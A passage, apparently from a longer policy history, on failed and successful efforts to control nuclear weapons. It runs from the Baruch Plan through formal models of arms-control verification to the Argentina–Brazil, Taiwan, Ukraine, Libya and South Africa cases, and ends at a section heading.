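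In the agreed version, the authority would take control of raw materials first, then production plants and finally explosives. The United States would share its knowledge in matching stages. Acheson wrote in his covering letter that the United States would have to stop making bombs "at some stage", but that it would not have to stop as soon as it proposed the plan, nor necessarily when the authority opened. The working plants would be on American soil until the last stages, so the United States would still be ahead if the plan broke down.

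Barnard and colleagues thought the plan's timing would affect whether other states accepted it but not whether it would work, and they left the timing to negotiators. But it was the hardest part to negotiate, because it also determined which country would be exposed to the other and for how long.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, to present the American proposal. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for a report that the government had already published, and he thought the report offered too little security. He told the UN commission on 14 June 1946 that violators must face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto it. Violations would include possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants and wilfully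 interfering with its work.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report does not discuss punishment. Wu writes that its consultants considered punishment a political question outside their competence. OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, attributes the omission to a wish not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. When Baruch's team proposed punishment, Acheson's committee and the consultants all opposed it as unworkable, but Truman approved it. Baruch also weakened the provision on mines after mining companies objected to international ownership. In his version, the authority would have "dominion" over deposits and would own the uranium once it was mined.

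Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union on 19 June. He proposed a treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons and requiring states to destroy all existing bombs within three months. Each state would punish violators under its own laws. One committee would then study the exchange of scientific information, and another how to make sure states complied. He insisted on keeping the veto.

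| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | Authority owns or leases them | Authority has "dominion" | National |
| Plants making bomb material | Authority owns them | Authority owns or manages them | National |
| American bombs | Given up at an unspecified stage | Given up once controls work | Destruction within three months |
| Punishment | Not discussed | Certain, for listed violations | National laws, with sanctions for later study |
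| Veto over punishment | Not discussed | None | Kept |

The commission worked on the American proposal for the rest of the year. At the end of December, ten of its twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's main points, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In March 1947 the Council sent the question back to the commission, which reported in May 1948 that it was deadlocked.

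### Rival explanations of the failure

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) review the record of 1944 to 1951 for lessons that might apply to later technologies such as AI. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. But the causes were not equally important.

The veto was the most public dispute but probably the least important. Zaidi and Dafoe consider it strategically almost worthless, since the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war, which no voting rule could prevent or guarantee. The United States had insisted on a veto in the UN Charter because it did not want others to order its troops into battle. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official whom Wu cites, thought Baruch's demand let the Soviet Union oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". In 1947 the Soviet Union suggested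 that the control body could decide some matters by majority vote, but the Americans did not pursue this. Even if they had, Gromyko would still have objected to the authority itself, because he considered international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable".

Soviet objections to inspectors had more substance. The commission's majority wanted inspectors to have "unimpeded rights of ingress, egress, and access" in every member state. The Soviet Union offered only periodic inspections of declared sites, rejected permanently stationed inspectors, and said almost nothing about finding secret plants. Its leaders feared that foreigners would discover its military weaknesses and undermine its closed political system.

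The Soviet Union's public position softened in late 1946, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* shows from cables between Joseph Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October a scientific adviser warned Molotov that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 9 November, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies within the Security Council system. The proposal committed him to little while its details remained vague, and he had already started a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center cautions that the cables do not show that he thought an agreement possible or desirable.

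The order of steps divided the two sides more deeply, because each side's proposal required the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to a survey of its uranium while the United States kept its bombs. The Americans would have lost little by stopping halfway, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check for a secret Soviet programme, which did exist. The Americans never specified what would have to happen before they gave up the bomb. In July 1946 Truman wrote to Baruch that they should not "throw away our gun" until they were sure nobody else could arm against them.

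Zaidi and Dafoe describe an earlier American plan with a more flexible schedule, which Byrnes presented in Moscow in December 1945. It allowed work on one stage to begin before the previous one was complete, which might have made the risks more equal but would not have removed them. According to Bechhoefer, the United States had disbanded so much of its army by January 1947 that it would have been left "naked" if the Soviet Union had accepted the Baruch Plan.

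Many of the plan's American supporters were also half-hearted. Zaidi and Dafoe find that the consultants believed in their proposal, and that fear of the bomb, the recent war and campaigning by scientists won it wide support. But some powerful officials backed it to reassure the public and to be able to blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed. Baruch preferred no agreement to further concessions, because he expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Few people could challenge this estimate, because it rested partly on a secret effort to corner the world's uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating only for propaganda. That July, less than a month after Baruch's speech, the US Navy held atomic tests at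 Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

Of the obstacles to the plan, Soviet determination to have a bomb is the hardest to discount. Stalin launched his crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the American plan, so it was not a response to the plan's terms. The Carnegie Endowment describes Stalin as close to getting a bomb when he rejected the plan, although his first test was still more than two and a half years away. Forty years later, Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". He added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his weapons either.

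Gromyko's account is a late recollection, and historians have had far more American documents than Soviet ones. But the date of the crash programme supports him, as does the Soviet Union's failure to offer any serious way of finding secret plants. The evidence best supports the view that the plan failed because Stalin was determined to build a bomb and Washington refused to disarm first. Each government had good reason to expect the other to keep or build a bomb, and neither proposal gave it a safe way to check. Better tactics on the veto would not have changed that, and a milder inspection system would still have had to find the programme Stalin was hiding.

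The consultants' technical argument had little influence on this. Most of the commission's members accepted that only an international owner could separate peaceful from military work, and in 1948 they complained that the Soviet Union was ignoring the technical facts. In Wu's view, the Americans had designed a control system without paying enough attention to what the Soviet Union would need to accept it. Some supporters had lost hope long before the talks ended, and by mid-1947 Oppenheimer was urging Baruch's successor to withdraw.

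The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped that November. Any later agreement to abolish the bomb would have to disarm at least two states and account for all the material they had already made.

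## When states accept a ban on their own programme

Truman and Stalin could each have avoided the cost of a nuclear arms race by accepting a ban, but neither did. Many other governments have since given up the option of having nuclear weapons. More than 30 states have explored that option, according to *Durable Institution Under Fire*, an article on the NPT, and nine have nuclear weapons today. Some of the rest lost interest or ran out of money. Others had working plants, or even warheads on their soil, and gave them up in a bargain with a rival or a stronger power.

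Political scientists have tried to work out when such bargains are possible. In the most developed theory, this depends on how much a state must reveal to prove that it is keeping its promise.

### A deal without inspectors

Arms races are wasteful because two states could in principle negotiate the outcome the race would produce without building the weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states don't do this because inspectors who check for a forbidden weapon may also learn where the army keeps its other weapons, or how badly equipped it is. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. They find the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state can prove its good faith by allowing inspections.

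Their argument rests on a mathematical model with two states. State B might build a new weapon, and state A wants to prevent it. The two keep dividing something they dispute, such as territory or influence, and each round has four steps:

1. A offers B a share, or else takes costly action against it, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up.
2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict.
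3. B decides whether to spend money on arming. Each attempt has a fixed chance of success.
4. If the attempt succeeds, A learns of it at once, because B gains by showing its new strength. If it fails, A may or may not detect it.

Without a deal, B arms and keeps A's inspectors out. In the article's appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that B refuses inspectors so that A learns nothing it could use in a fight. B has no need to hide the arming itself, because A already assumes it. A government that refuses inspectors may therefore not be hiding anything forbidden.

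Under a deal, A gives B a better share for as long as it sees no sign of arming. The deal can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that one attempt at arming succeeds, k is the cost of the attempt, and τ is the chance that A detects a failed attempt. G is how much better off B would be with the weapon than under A's punishment. S is the surplus, the total the two states save by avoiding arming and conflict, and so the most A can offer B. The discount factor δ is the weight both states give to the next round relative to this one.

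The right-hand side is B's expected gain from an attempt, minus its cost. The left-hand side is what B stands to lose. Cheating ends the deal if the attempt works, or if it fails and A notices, so the chance of losing the reward is λ + τ(1 − λ).

Suppose that δ is 0.9, λ is 0.1, k is 0.05, S is 1 and G is 3. The temptation is 0.9 × 0.1 × 3 − 0.05, or 0.22. The expected loss is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), or 0.09 + 0.81τ. The deal therefore holds only if τ is at least 0.13 ÷ 0.81, about 0.16. A can keep B to the deal without inspectors if its spies and satellites notice roughly one failed attempt in six. This is enough because B needs ten attempts on average to succeed, and the chance that ten failed attempts in a row go unnoticed is only about 17 percent.

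The answer depends on how fast B can arm. If each attempt had a 20 percent chance of success, A would need to detect 43 percent of the failures. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a country with skilled nuclear engineers needs closer monitoring than one without them. They also expect a cap to need less monitoring than a ban, because a few hidden warheads matter less when a state may keep a hundred than when it may keep none.

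### How access can destroy a deal

If A's own intelligence falls short of the required level, B can make up the difference by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman prove that this always works when inspectors learn only whether B is arming, even if B could arm quickly and A would respond slowly. With perfect monitoring, A is no worse off if B breaks the deal than if there had been no deal, and both save money if B keeps it.

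Real inspectors usually learn more. If they help A find targets or plot with B's domestic opponents, A's prospects in a conflict improve, and A has less reason to go on paying for peace. The surplus then shrinks, which raises the chance of detection that the deal needs. With the other numbers unchanged, the relation is as follows:

| Surplus left after inspectors gain access | Chance of detection needed per round |
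|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 |
| Below about 0.24 | No level is enough |

Suppose that A alone would detect 10 percent of failed attempts, too few for a deal. Visits to civilian plants raise this to 50 percent and leave a surplus of 0.75, so the deal works. If the same plants were inside military bases, the visits would still raise detection to 50 percent, but they would expose so much that the surplus would fall to 0.4, and the deal would need a detection rate of about 57 percent. Unlimited access might raise detection to 90 percent, but it would leave a surplus of 0.2, and A would then rather use what it had learned than keep the bargain. The deal would fail because B would refuse unlimited access and A would not trust partial access.

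Between the world wars, governments agreed to limit arms where they could do without inspections. The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 limited large warships and provided for no inspections. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, and the British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary". Limits on armies and air forces were harder to check, because factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft and conscription could produce soldiers quickly. France insisted on inspections before it would limit either. Britain refused them, partly because inspectors would have seen how few supplies its forces had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The governments never agreed on limits for land or air forces.

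Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped all their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The trade-off between verification and military secrecy eased during the negotiations. In the first talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have given Soviet inspectors access to stealth technology and radar. In the second round, the Americans asked to monitor only one Soviet production plant, using a sensor that could identify banned missiles as they left without revealing the design of other missiles. The Soviet leadership decided that its generals were objecting more to hide incompetence than to protect military power.

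These cases support the theory best where officials wrote down their fears, as the British cabinet did in the 1930s and the CIA did in 1951. There is less evidence from the Soviet side. Coe and Vaynman also chose which cases to study, although the arms races they cover account for about 40 percent of world military spending over two centuries. In Iraq, the office that hid weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, but American officials mostly took resistance to inspection as proof of guilt.

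An international body can help avoid the trade-off. The state opens its sites to the body, which tells the rival only whether the state is complying. But the rival must trust the body to report violations, and the inspected state must trust that none of the inspectors are spies. Coe and Vaynman note that American intelligence reportedly penetrated UNSCOM.

### Two properties of a technology

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what states want to ban. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that the label "dual use" is too crude, because nearly every technology has both civilian and military uses. They distinguish two properties instead.

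Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical features, how engineers develop it, where armed forces deploy it, and how quickly an owner could convert a civilian version. Low distinguishability makes cheating harder to detect, so states need more intrusive inspections.

Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. High integration makes each inspection more dangerous to the inspected state. An inspector in a drone factory may learn about many other weapons and about commercial products, while an inspector in a uranium plant learns little about tanks or aircraft.

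Vaynman and Volpe applied the two measures to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some changed category over time, so there were 29 cases in total.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Two cases: long-range rockets since 1970, and satellites before 1970. States reached agreements on both. | Sixteen cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Many agreements, which states checked through intelligence or narrow inspections. |
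| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Six cases. Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons, but none on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles. | Five cases: cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and satellites since 1970. The only agreement was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. |

"Dual Use Deception" (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) predicts that AI will fall into a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspections would reveal too much sensitive information. Anti-satellite weapons moved into this zone over time. In the 1960s American analysts could tell a Soviet scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb, and the two governments banned nuclear weapons in orbit without any inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair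 it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned weapons, the Americans refused, and three sets of talks in the following decade ended without a treaty. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might solve the problem of detection but would expose too much sensitive information.

States can usually tolerate intrusive nuclear inspections because nuclear plants are separate from other military work. The inspections have to be intrusive because civilian and military enrichment plants look much alike. In 1967, West Germany worried that Soviet citizens working as IAEA inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but it raised no wider military objection. Its officials also saw that inspections could convince Moscow there was no German bomb.

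The grid explains a good deal, but the evidence for it is limited. Vaynman and Volpe scored both the technologies and the results themselves, rated each property only "high" or "low", and had just two cases in the most favourable cell. They attribute the success of Soviet–American missile talks in the 1970s to changes in the missiles, which had moved into silos and no longer looked like space rockets, but Coe and Vaynman attribute it to better satellites. Both changes probably helped.

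Defeated states have less choice than the grid implies. After the First World War, the Allies sent inspectors into Germany, where many of the roughly 7,000 factories could make both civilian and military goods. Rhein-Metall disguised artillery production as railway work. France and Britain nevertheless thought the inspections were good enough to reveal whether Germany was rearming, a risk of exposure that Germany had to accept because it had lost the war.

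### Timing and outside enforcement

States sometimes reach a deal after refusing one for years, even though a technology's properties change slowly. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), explains the timing through domestic politics. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states, and argues that agreements become more likely when a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest makes a state harder to predict.

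She describes two ways in which doubt about another state leads to an agreement, the opposite of what most scholars of international relations would expect. In the first, a government that is, for example, 90 percent sure its adversary would cheat will not bother to negotiate. If a change of leadership cuts that confidence to near 50 percent, a deal becomes worth the risk, though only with intensive monitoring. In the second, a government that trusted its neighbour informally may want a written agreement once the neighbour's politics become unstable, and light reporting is enough.

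The INF Treaty fits her account of the gamble. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's political troubles, including the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republicans' losses in the 1986 elections. But governments change far more often than they sign such treaties, so political upheaval can make an agreement possible without making it likely.

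Some bans are also less voluntary than this suggests. Coe and Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) combines the view that the NPT is a grand bargain, which most members joined willingly because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers, with the view that it is a cartel through which the nuclear powers keep others out. It argues that for the treaty to work, the United States and the Soviet Union had to coerce a few states that still wanted the bomb, and that they could do so only because most states complied without coercion. The two powers also had to act together, because if only one had restrained its allies, the other could have exploited it.

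The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes how the two superpowers came to cooperate. Coe and Vaynman trace their cooperation to the trouble that nuclear-armed France and China caused them. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), Nuti replies that Moscow worried most about West Germany, and that the United States changed course once Soviet missiles could reach it. His objection is about motive and does not affect the claim that enforcement needed both powers.

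That claim matters more now that the cooperation is weakening. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that rivalry among the United States, China and Russia is eroding the system that superpower cooperation once supported, and that Russia and China now obstruct sanctions they used to back. *The End of Inhibition* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) likewise concludes that American policy against the spread of nuclear weapons is becoming less effective.

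### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Four cases show how these conditions work in practice. In each, a state gave up a weapons option for a different reason. South Africa, a further case, secretly dismantled its bombs before it joined the NPT.

Argentina and Brazil were rivals for influence in South America, and both had uranium enrichment plants that no international inspector could enter. Neither belonged to the NPT in the early 1990s (Mallea 2025, *Claves históricas de la identidad nuclear argentino-brasileña*). They considered the treaty unfair because it let five states keep their nuclear weapons.

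Argentina and Brazil built trust in small steps over eleven years. In 1980, their military presidents, Jorge Videla and João Figueiredo, signed a nuclear cooperation agreement, and technical experts began to meet informally. Cooperation grew after elected government returned to Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1985, according to Physics Today's *ABACC to the future*. Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney later toured each other's once-secret plants. In November 1990, their successors, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor de Mello, agreed at Foz do Iguaçu to set up a common accounting system and inspect each other's sites.

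In July 1991, Brazil and Argentina created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), with headquarters in Rio de Janeiro. Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine plants, and Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian ones. That December, the two states and ABACC signed an agreement with the IAEA that gave it a role in verification, so that other governments did not have to rely on the word of the two neighbours.

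The transparency–security trade-off was mild here because neither country was preparing to attack the other, and inspectors could learn little about either army from the nuclear plants. Each country also kept its enrichment plants and gave up only the right to make weapons with them. According to NEI Magazine, a neighbour's inspectors are unusually well motivated because their own country would suffer most if they missed something.

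Vaynman's theory fits less well here, because generals started the cooperation that elected governments later sped up. Mutual inspection also did not remove every worry about secrets. In 2004 Brazil screened off centrifuges at its Resende plant from IAEA inspectors, saying it was protecting its designs, and Brazil and the IAEA settled on partial visual access. NEI Magazine reported that neither country intended to accept the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access than ordinary safeguards do.

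### Taiwan and its protector

Taiwan began working towards a bomb after China's first nuclear test in 1964. It bought a research reactor from Canada that was well suited to making plutonium, and built laboratories to extract the plutonium. It had also joined the NPT, so the work broke its commitment not to seek nuclear weapons.

American officials could put pressure on Taiwan because it relied on the United States for its defence against China, for weapons and for the fuel in its nuclear power stations. In 1976, after American protests, Taiwan's premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised to stop extracting plutonium. The following year the United States demanded that Taiwan dismantle the relevant facilities, and Taiwan largely complied.

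Taiwan resumed secret nuclear work in the 1980s. By then the United States had recognised the government in Beijing and ended its defence treaty with Taiwan, so Taiwan got less protection in return for promising restraint than before. Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, was passing information to the CIA. He left for the United States in January 1988, and within weeks American officials pressed Taiwan's new president, Lee Teng-hui, to shut the institute's reactor permanently.

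A protector can monitor an ally effectively because the ally can reveal its secrets with little fear of attack. Taiwan had little reason to fear that the United States would use its secrets to attack it, but it did fear abandonment. The protector must also maintain its support, because the threat to withdraw it weakens as the support shrinks. Allies can put pressure on their protector too. A 2018 Carnegie Endowment article by Tristan Volpe cites a 1975 American intelligence finding that several allies had tried to win concessions by hinting that they might build bombs. Japan, for instance, was bargaining for the return of Okinawa.

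### Ukraine and the price of warheads

Ukraine inherited its nuclear arsenal when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. About 1,900 strategic warheads were left on its territory, along with missiles and bombers. Russia kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine's engineers could eventually have worked around them, but the country had no plants to make new bomb material, and its economy was collapsing.

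Ukraine's government promised in 1992 to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory, then spent two years negotiating the terms. In January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that the warheads would go to Russia. In return, Ukraine would get fuel for its power reactors, to compensate for the uranium in the warheads, and American money to help dismantle the missiles and silos.

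In the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States made political commitments to Ukraine in return for its nuclear disarmament. They promised to respect its independence and existing borders, and not to use force or economic pressure against it. They also promised to seek help from the Security Council if anyone attacked Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult if anyone questioned the commitments. The English text uses the word "assurances", which American officials preferred to "guarantees" because it did not commit the United States to fight. Ukraine joined the NPT on the day the memorandum was signed, and the last warheads left the country in 1996.

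Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. It vetoed the Security Council resolutions that followed. The memorandum had left enforcement to a body in which one of its signatories could block action.

The main difficulty in this deal was that Ukraine could not verify whether Russia would still honour its promise twenty years later. Monitoring was a smaller problem, because the other side could count the warheads as trains carried them away, and Ukraine could not make more.

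### Libya's exposed programme

Libya joined the NPT in 1975 and later broke it by buying centrifuges and a bomb design from A. Q. Khan's network. It also had a stock of mustard gas. In March 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, Libyan envoys offered the British government talks on these weapons. That October, American and British officials had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to an Italian port, where inspectors removed the cargo. Libya announced on 19 December that it would end all its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes.

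American and British teams, working with the IAEA, began removing equipment and documents the next month. The United States lifted most of its economic sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

Officials in Washington credited the invasion of Iraq, but Libya had sought to end its isolation for years. Martin Indyk, an American diplomat who took part in secret talks in 1999, later wrote that the Libyans had offered then to discuss their weapons. The seizure of the ship proved that Western intelligence had penetrated the supply network. In the model's terms, Libya learned that its chance of detection was much higher than it had thought, just as the United States was showing in Iraq what punishment might look like.

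Libya's deal also came early, when much of the equipment was still in crates. Bas and Coe argue in *Give Peace a (Second) Chance* (2018) that deals to stop a nuclear programme tend to come either early or when the state seems close to success. A late deal is backed by the threat of immediate conflict rather than sanctions, but it must also offer the state more, so a state that expects one will turn down an early deal. Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, had been caught and had little prospect of getting close to success.

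In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi. The Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and NATO aircraft attacked his army. Rebels killed him that October.

### The next bargain

Within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the United States had used promises of better relations to disarm Libya and then attacked it. In 2018, when the US national security adviser, John Bolton, proposed Libya as a model for disarming North Korea, North Korea threatened to cancel a summit.

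Arguably, neither country gave up a usable deterrent. Ukraine could not launch its missiles, and it would have lost Western aid and recognition by keeping them, when it was at its weakest. Libya was years from a bomb, and a bomb might not have stopped the rebellion that overthrew Gaddafi. So there are good reasons to doubt that either state would have been safer had it refused. But the next government to face such an offer will ask whether it can trust the promises that come with it. Russia attacked Ukraine after promising not to, and states that had welcomed Libya's disarmament later used force against it.

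In the model, a deal works because B would lose a future reward by cheating. If B expects to collect only half of that reward, because A or its successors may break their word, the effect is the same as halving the surplus. In the earlier example, the required chance of detection rises from 0.16 to 0.43. Breaking a promise to one state can therefore make stricter inspection necessary in another, and the second state has more reason to fear what inspectors will learn.

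The timing adds to the risk of disarming. Ukraine gave up its warheads and Libya its centrifuges within a few years, but the promises made in return had to last indefinitely. Iran has seen both cases, its own sites were bombed in 2025 and 2026, and its government now refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad. A state that expects to be attacked after it disarms has an obvious reason to keep what it has, though Iran has other motives too.

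Argentina and Brazil avoided this problem because their obligations matched and both kept their plants, so each could return to enriching without limits if the other cheated. Their arrangement has lasted since 1991, but it is less final than Libya's and would not reassure neighbours who thought a government was determined to build a bomb. Where a state must hand over equipment permanently, negotiators can at least spread the payments and removals over the same period so that neither side has to finish first.

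Joint projects pose a smaller version of the same problem, since a member can usually leave with the skills its staff have gained. The two forms compare as follows:

| | Joint project | Ban on a state's own programme |
|---|---|---|
| What the state gains | A share of a plant, its products or its results, at less than the full cost | Restraint by a rival, protection, payment or an end to sanctions |
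| What it loses | Money and sole control, and in some projects the freedom to run its own industry as it likes | The option of the weapon, and sometimes the equipment, material and jobs as well |
| What it reveals | Its technology, to partners and their contractors, as URENCO's German partner found | Its sites and stocks, to inspectors and possibly through them to an enemy |
| What it can take back on leaving | The knowledge of its staff, but its money only with difficulty: Iran waited until 1991 for France to repay its Eurodif loan | Its legal freedom, after a notice period, and any equipment the ban left in place. North Korea restarted its frozen reactor within months, while Libya had nothing left to restart |

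## Testing a state's declaration

A government that accepts a ban usually starts by declaring what it has. Inspectors use the declaration to build a baseline, which records the programme's sites, materials and equipment on a given date. They measure all later changes against it. If the baseline omits a stockpile, the state can dismantle everything on its list in front of inspectors and still have weapons.

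### Correct and complete

A declaration is correct if its entries match what is there, so that a store listed as holding 40 drums of a chemical holds 40 drums. A declaration is complete if it includes everything the agreement covers.

A state can pass every check on the correctness of its declaration while building weapons at undeclared sites. Before 1991, the IAEA regularly inspected three South African facilities: a research reactor and a laboratory at the Pelindaba nuclear centre, and the Koeberg power station. Kelley (2023), an American weapons engineer who took part in the IAEA's later inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that inspectors never found weapons work there. The bomb factory was about 15 kilometres from Pelindaba. South Africa broke no rule by leaving it out, because its agreements covered only particular facilities. Iraq,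 by contrast, had promised to declare all its nuclear material, but omitted a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim that also produced uranium concentrate.

Inspectors can never fully prove that a state's declaration is complete. They can only search for what it left out, and finding nothing is stronger evidence when the search was more likely to detect a hidden stock. Suppose inspectors initially think there is a 30 percent chance that a state has one. If their search would find such a stock 80 percent of the time, finding nothing cuts that chance to about 8 percent. If it would find one only 20 percent of the time, the chance is still about 26 percent.

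### Material accountancy

Nuclear inspectors can narrow the search by keeping accounts, because uranium and plutonium do not disappear. At the end of each period the plant's operator measures the stock, and inspectors calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The gap between recorded and measured material is rarely zero, even in a plant that has diverted nothing, because every measurement has an error and some material sticks to pipes and filters. Inspectors therefore compare the gap with its standard error, σ. Raising an alarm only when the gap exceeds 1.65σ limits false alarms to 5 percent of the time. A real loss must then be 3.3σ, which is 1.65σ above the threshold, to have a 95 percent chance of triggering the alarm.

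The IAEA measures such losses against the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. For uranium the agency counts only uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope that sustains the explosion. The significant quantity is 25 kilograms of U-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent U-235) and 75 kilograms in uranium below that level.

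In a large plant, a significant quantity can be smaller than the measurement error. Suppose a plant extracts 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the standard error is 1 percent, or 80 kilograms. The smallest loss that yearly accounts would reliably detect is 264 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities. A loss of 8 kilograms would be enough for a bomb, but inspectors could not distinguish it from ordinary error in the accounts. They can reduce the problem by balancing the accounts more often and by using cameras and seals, but the error still grows with the size of the plant.

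Some critics think the thresholds are too high. A paper published by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, cites a recommendation to cut the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. It also shows how much the count depends on enrichment. A stock of 375 kilograms of uranium enriched to just under 20 percent contains about 75 kilograms of U-235 and counts as one significant quantity. Further enrichment would turn it into about 80 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, which counts as three.

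### Other evidence

Accounts cover only the material that someone has entered in them, so inspectors also look for other evidence. A plant's operating records show when it ran. From these, inspectors can calculate how much it could have produced and compare the result with the declaration. Interviews with staff help explain odd entries, and interviewing them separately makes an invented story harder to sustain.

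Samples can contradict a declaration even if staff don't help. Inspectors wipe surfaces to collect particles too small to see, and laboratories measure their isotopes. In North Korea in 1992, samples of plutonium and waste should have matched but did not. A sample can show that material was present, but not why. In South Africa, Kelley writes, inspectors unexpectedly found highly enriched uranium at a site for explosive tests. They traced it to a workshop that had handled both natural and highly enriched uranium, where one had contaminated the other.

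Satellite images can reveal a site that a state has not listed, but they seldom show what is inside it. Intelligence services can also point inspectors to hidden sites, but they choose what to share. According to Kelley, the United States knew about the uranium work at Al Qaim but the IAEA did not. American aircraft bombed the plant in January 1991, before any inspector had asked to see it.

### South Africa's six bombs

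In 1971 a South African minister approved a plan to use nuclear explosions in mining and construction, and the country's bomb programme grew out of it. Accounts differ on when the aim changed to weapons. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) says the prime minister approved a limited weapons programme in 1974. Stumpf (1995), who headed South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, dates the official change to about 1977. By then Cuban troops were fighting in Angola, and other countries were restricting sales of arms and nuclear fuel to South Africa, mainly because of apartheid.

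In August 1977, the superpowers noticed test shafts in the Kalahari desert, apparently through their satellites. Under diplomatic pressure, South Africa abandoned the site. It continued to enrich uranium at the Y Plant, a pilot plant next to Pelindaba, and completed its first bomb in November 1979. Armscor, the state arms company, built five more between 1982 and 1989. All six used the simplest design, which fires one piece of uranium into another. Stumpf puts the cost of the whole programme at about $200 million.

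The government planned to keep the bombs secret, reveal them privately to powers such as the United States if its territory came under threat, and test one if that failed. It never went beyond the first step. In 1989, with the threat from outside fading and political reform under way, the new president, F. W. de Klerk, decided to end the programme and join the NPT. On 26 February 1990, he ordered officials to dismantle the six bombs and an unfinished seventh. Workers melted down the uranium cores, and the last of the metal went back to the Atomic Energy Corporation on the night of 5 September 1991.

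South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and signed a full safeguards agreement on 16 September. It did not disclose that it had built nuclear bombs, but the inventory it sent to the IAEA on 30 October included the uranium from them. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019), the weapons programme had reportedly produced about 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 80 percent or more, which is at least twelve significant quantities. The Arms Control Association's *Designing Denuclearization Regimes* reports that inspectors were suspicious of such a large stock of metal but kept their suspicions to themselves.

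The IAEA's members had asked its Director General to verify that the inventory was complete. Stumpf argues that this request covered only existing materials and facilities, and that the NPT's obligations apply only from the day a state joins, so South Africa had no duty to reveal a programme it had already ended. On that reading, South Africa's declaration could be complete without mentioning its six bombs, as long as it listed all the uranium from them.

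De Klerk disclosed South Africa's nuclear weapons programme to parliament on 24 March 1993. Officials had finished destroying most of the classified documents the day before. He offered the IAEA full access to the former weapons facilities and their records, and two IAEA staff already in the country visited the main facilities the next day.

### Twenty-one months of old records

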